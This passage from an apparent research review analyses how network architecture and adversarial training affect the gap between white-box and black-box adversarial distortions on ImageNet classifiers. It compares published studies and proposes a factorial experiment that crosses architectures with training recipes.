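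AlexNet (2012) accounts for much of the spread between architectures. Its accuracy is only 56.8%, while the other ordinary models range from 74.9% to 85.9%, so its half-distortions cover a smaller and presumably easier set of images. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, attacked 18 ImageNet networks and found AlexNet the most robust. The trends were the same when they repeated the test on 327 images that all 18 networks classify correctly, which suggests that the smaller, easier set of images doesn't explain AlexNet's high white-box distortion.

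Low accuracy alone can't explain the adversarially trained ResNet-50's ratio of 3.9. The model is only 60.8% accurate, and the two least accurate models in ROBIC have the two lowest ratios, but AlexNet is even less accurate and its ratio is almost three times as high.

EfficientNet EdgeTPU Small differs slightly in architecture from the other three EfficientNets because Google's engineers redesigned parts of it to run fast on a particular chip. The factor of 2 that Maho and colleagues report comes from comparing its white-box half-distortion of 0.15 with AdvProp's 0.31. Among the other three networks, the largest factor is 1.8 for either distortion. Excluding the EdgeTPU network doesn't change the comparison of ratios, since its R of 21 equals the plain EfficientNet's.

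The most serious problem is that the only adversarially trained network is a ResNet-50, whose result is consistent with two different effects of training. Adversarial training might divide every network's ratio by about 7, which would lower AlexNet's to 1.6 and that of DPN-68b, the network with the highest ratio, to 6.6. Or it might bring every network's ratio to about 4, which would lower AlexNet's threefold and DPN-68b's twelvefold. Architecture would then hardly matter after adversarial training.

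### Different architectures with the same defence

The RobustBlack study offers some evidence, because Djilani and colleagues attacked several architectures that had the same type of defence. Three ResNets had simple adversarial training. Four larger networks combined adversarial training with heavy data augmentation, weight averaging during training, and other additions. The table shows success rates at 4/255 for AutoAttack, which is mostly white-box, and for Square, which uses the model's output scores.

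| Model | Defence | AutoAttack (%) | Square (%) | AutoAttack divided by Square | R implied by an exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Simple | 50.5 | 20.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Simple | 43.8 | 16.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | Simple | 42.9 | 15.1 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Extended | 28.0 | 8.9 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Swin-B | Extended | 27.1 | 8.7 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Extended | 26.0 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
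| Swin-L | Extended | 26.0 | 8.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

With the extended defence, the architecture makes almost no difference. Square's success rates on the two convolutional ConvNeXts and the two Swin transformers are within 0.3 percentage points of each other. Doubling the network's size lowers AutoAttack's success rate by one or two points and barely changes Square's.

The results for the seven networks don't show whether the defence or the architecture makes the lower group more robust, because Djilani and colleagues tested the extended defence only on ConvNeXt and Swin networks and the simple defence only on ResNets. They conclude that large-scale data augmentation is the best defence against black-box attacks, but newer architectures or larger networks could explain the same results.

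The quotients of success rates in the fifth column equal the distortion ratio R only if both success rates grow in proportion to the distortion budget, and this fails once an attack succeeds on most images. In the invented example from the previous section, R is 30 for the ordinary network and 4.5 for the adversarially trained one. At a budget of 4, the success rates are 100% and 60% for the ordinary network, a quotient of 1.7, and 75% and 27% for the adversarially trained network, a quotient of 2.8. The adversarially trained network therefore has the larger gap by this measure, although its R is less than a sixth of the ordinary network's.

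Converting success rates into a ratio requires assuming a shape for the curves. The last column of the table assumes ROBIC's exponential curve and gives values between 3.1 and 3.5 for all seven networks. If success grew linearly instead, R would equal the quotient in the fifth column, between 2.5 and 3.1. These estimates aren't comparable with ROBIC's 3.9 because they concern l∞ distortions and a score-based attacker. Under either assumption, the ratio varies little between very different adversarially trained networks. This favours the idea that adversarial training brings architectures to similar ratios, but only measured minimal distortions could confirm it.

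AutoAttack and Square succeed most often against ResNet-18, the smallest network, but all ten transfer attacks succeed less often against it than against ResNet-50, perhaps because their surrogate, a Wide ResNet-50, is more similar to ResNet-50. The differences are at most about one percentage point.

### The case for architecture

Su and colleagues made an early case that architecture matters more than size. Networks from the same family, such as the ResNets or the DenseNets, had similar white-box distortions whatever their depth. Among the networks with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness, distortion fell linearly with the logarithm of the error rate. Halving the error rate reduced the l∞ distortion by an amount equal to more than half of AlexNet's distortion.

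ROBIC's newer models don't follow this pattern. Without AlexNet, the correlation between accuracy and white-box half-distortion over the 13 ordinary models is weakly positive (+0.29). Both studies used networks whose developers chose the training recipes, so neither isolates the effect of architecture. Su and colleagues' only black-box attacks were transfer attacks, which worked mostly between networks of the same family, except that changes crafted on VGG networks fooled all the other networks well.

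Differences between architectures can look large after adversarial training too. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) adversarially trained 12 networks with an l∞ budget of 4/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget ranged from 34.1% for ResNet-50 to 62.3% for Swin-L. If accuracy falls either exponentially or linearly as the perturbation grows, Swin-L's white-box l∞ half-distortion is two to three times ResNet-50's.

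Some of that difference comes from training, because the recipes differed too, as Reznik and colleagues note. Liu and colleagues found that adding augmentation, label smoothing and weight averaging to the training of Swin-S, a smaller version of Swin-L, raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.7% to 55.6%, with most of the gain coming from mixup. They also attacked three ResNet-50s that different groups had trained adversarially, and accuracy ranged from 30.9% to 36.9%.

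Liu and colleagues found that networks with more white-box robustness generally also resist transfer attacks better. This suggests that a better architecture helps against both kinds of attack. R would stay constant only if it helped against both by the same factor, which the finding doesn't establish.

The clearest separation of architecture from training comes from Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*. They tested six architectures of similar size with four versions of adversarial training, each adding one improvement to the previous version:

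1. Start from random weights and use only basic augmentation.
2. Start from a network that already classifies ordinary images well.
3. Add heavy augmentation.
4. Train for 300 epochs instead of 50.

The six architectures were a ConvNeXt, a simplified ConvNeXt and a ViT, each in two versions with different "stems", the first layers of the network. A patch stem cuts the image into separate squares, while a convolutional stem shrinks it gradually with small overlapping filters.

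All 24 combinations used an l∞ training budget of 4/255. Singh and colleagues attacked them with the same l∞ budget and also with an l2 norm of 2, which is a distortion of about 1.3. In a complete grid like this, the variance of the 24 accuracies splits exactly into a part due to the average differences between training versions, a part due to the average differences between architectures, and a remainder. Applied to their published accuracies, the split is:

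| Source of variance | Under l∞ attack | Under l2 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training version | 76% | 29% |
| Architecture | 20% | 58% |
| Remainder | 4% | 13% |

Training matters more under l∞ attacks, while architecture matters more under l2 attacks. Much of this reversal comes from the stem. Replacing the patch stem with a convolutional one raises accuracy by 2.5 points on average under l∞ attacks, but by 10 points under l2 attacks. ROBIC's attacks minimise the l2 norm, so the stem could strongly affect its white-box figures for networks with l∞ training. Singh and colleagues did not include ordinarily trained networks, whose accuracy under these attacks would be close to zero. Including them would greatly increase training's share.

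In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) covered many more architectures. They trained 36 networks with a form of adversarial training that takes less compute and an l∞ budget of two grey levels, then measured accuracy under 20-step PGD at budgets from one to five. Interpolating between these accuracies gives an l∞ half-distortion of 1.9 to 2.6 grey levels for the 29 convolutional networks, which all had the same training settings, and 1.6 to 2.2 for the seven transformers. Architecture changes white-box distortion by at most a factor of 1.6 here, even though the networks range from 2.6 million to 304 million parameters.

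Adversarial training may even shrink the differences between architectures. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) includes four architectures trained on 100 ImageNet classes with five perturbation budgets, presumably measured in the l2 norm. Under an attack with a budget of 0.25, the four ordinary networks keep between 50% and 69% of their clean accuracy. The versions trained with a budget of 3 keep between 67% and 71% under an attack with that budget, which is 12 times as large.

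These results are for white-box attacks, but Awad and colleagues also tested transfer attacks at a budget of 16 grey levels. Adversarially trained targets averaged 48.1% accuracy when the surrogates were ordinary networks and 13.2% when the surrogates were also adversarially trained. For pairs of adversarially trained networks in which one was convolutional and the other a transformer, the published averages imply an accuracy of about 22%. Similar training therefore seems to matter more than similar architecture when choosing a surrogate to attack a robust target.

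Adversarially trained surrogates also worked slightly better against ordinary targets, whereas Djilani and colleagues found the opposite. The difference may arise because training with a budget of two grey levels produces only mildly robust surrogates.

### The missing experiment

To separate the two influences on R, researchers would need to train every architecture in a set with every recipe in another set, then measure both distortions with the same attacks. They could then write the result for architecture a and recipe t as

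ln R(a, t) = m + A(a) + T(t) + I(a, t) + e.

Here m is the overall average, A(a) is the average effect of the architecture, and T(t) is the average effect of the recipe. The interaction, I(a, t), is how far a particular combination departs from the sum of those two effects, and e is the random variation between training runs. Each combination needs at least two runs, because with only one the interaction can't be separated from random variation.

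Training and architecture have multiplicative effects on distortion, and taking logarithms makes these effects additive. A recipe's effect on ln R is its effect on log black-box distortion minus its effect on log white-box distortion, so it is easy to see how much each contributes. If every combination of architecture and recipe has the same number of runs, the total variance of ln R is the sum of the variances due to architecture, recipe, their interaction and chance.

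Whether training or architecture explains more of the variance would depend on which training recipes the experiment includes, as ROBIC's figures illustrate. Suppose adversarial training divided the ratio of each of the 12 architectures by 7.2, as it did for torchvision's ResNet-50. In a grid with ordinary and adversarial training, the recipe would account for 87% of the variance and architecture for 13%, ignoring chance. If AdvProp replaced adversarial training and divided every ratio by 1.5, the recipe's share would be 22%.

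The interaction between training and architecture would show whether adversarial training brings architectures to similar ratios. *NERO-Net* (2026), which uses an evolutionary search to design robust networks, raises the concern that many studies of architecture rely on adversarial training, which makes the architecture's own contribution hard to isolate. A grid that includes ordinary training would address this by giving the effect of architecture both with and without adversarial examples.

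Training every architecture with the same recipe is difficult. Awad and colleagues used a different optimiser for their transformers because the one for convolutional networks lowered the transformers' accuracy. When Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt adversarially from random weights with heavy augmentation, the training failed. AdvProp needs batch normalisation, which most transformers lack. Researchers could run the grid once with identical settings and once with settings tuned separately for each architecture, using the same amount of compute to tune each one. If the shares of the gap due to training and to architecture were similar across the two runs, the choice of settings would matter little.

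The measurements should use images that all the networks classify correctly and keep the smallest distortion found by any of several black-box attacks on each image, as in Maho and colleagues' study of transfer attacks.

A grid that crosses architectures with training methods is feasible. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) combines four architectures with four training or defence methods and four image sizes, giving 64 networks per dataset. Most of these started from pretrained weights, which saves much of the training computation.

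Researchers could also start without training any networks. Awad and colleagues have released their adversarially trained networks, and ordinary versions of all 36 architectures are publicly available. ROBIC takes 43 seconds per image on ResNet-50, so measuring 72 networks of that size on 1,000 images each would take about 36 days on one machine, or a few days on ten. The ordinary versions were trained with different recipes, but comparing the 29 convolutional networks that had identical adversarial training would show how much R varies with architecture alone.

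Another set of measurements probably already exists, because Maho and colleagues needed both distortions for each of their 48 models to compute their transfer scores. These models cover 15 architecture families and include the plain, AdvProp and Noisy Student versions of EfficientNet-B0. Publishing the distortions would triple the number of ImageNet models with a known ratio from these attacks and would show whether the high ratio of CoaT-Lite Small is typical of transformers.
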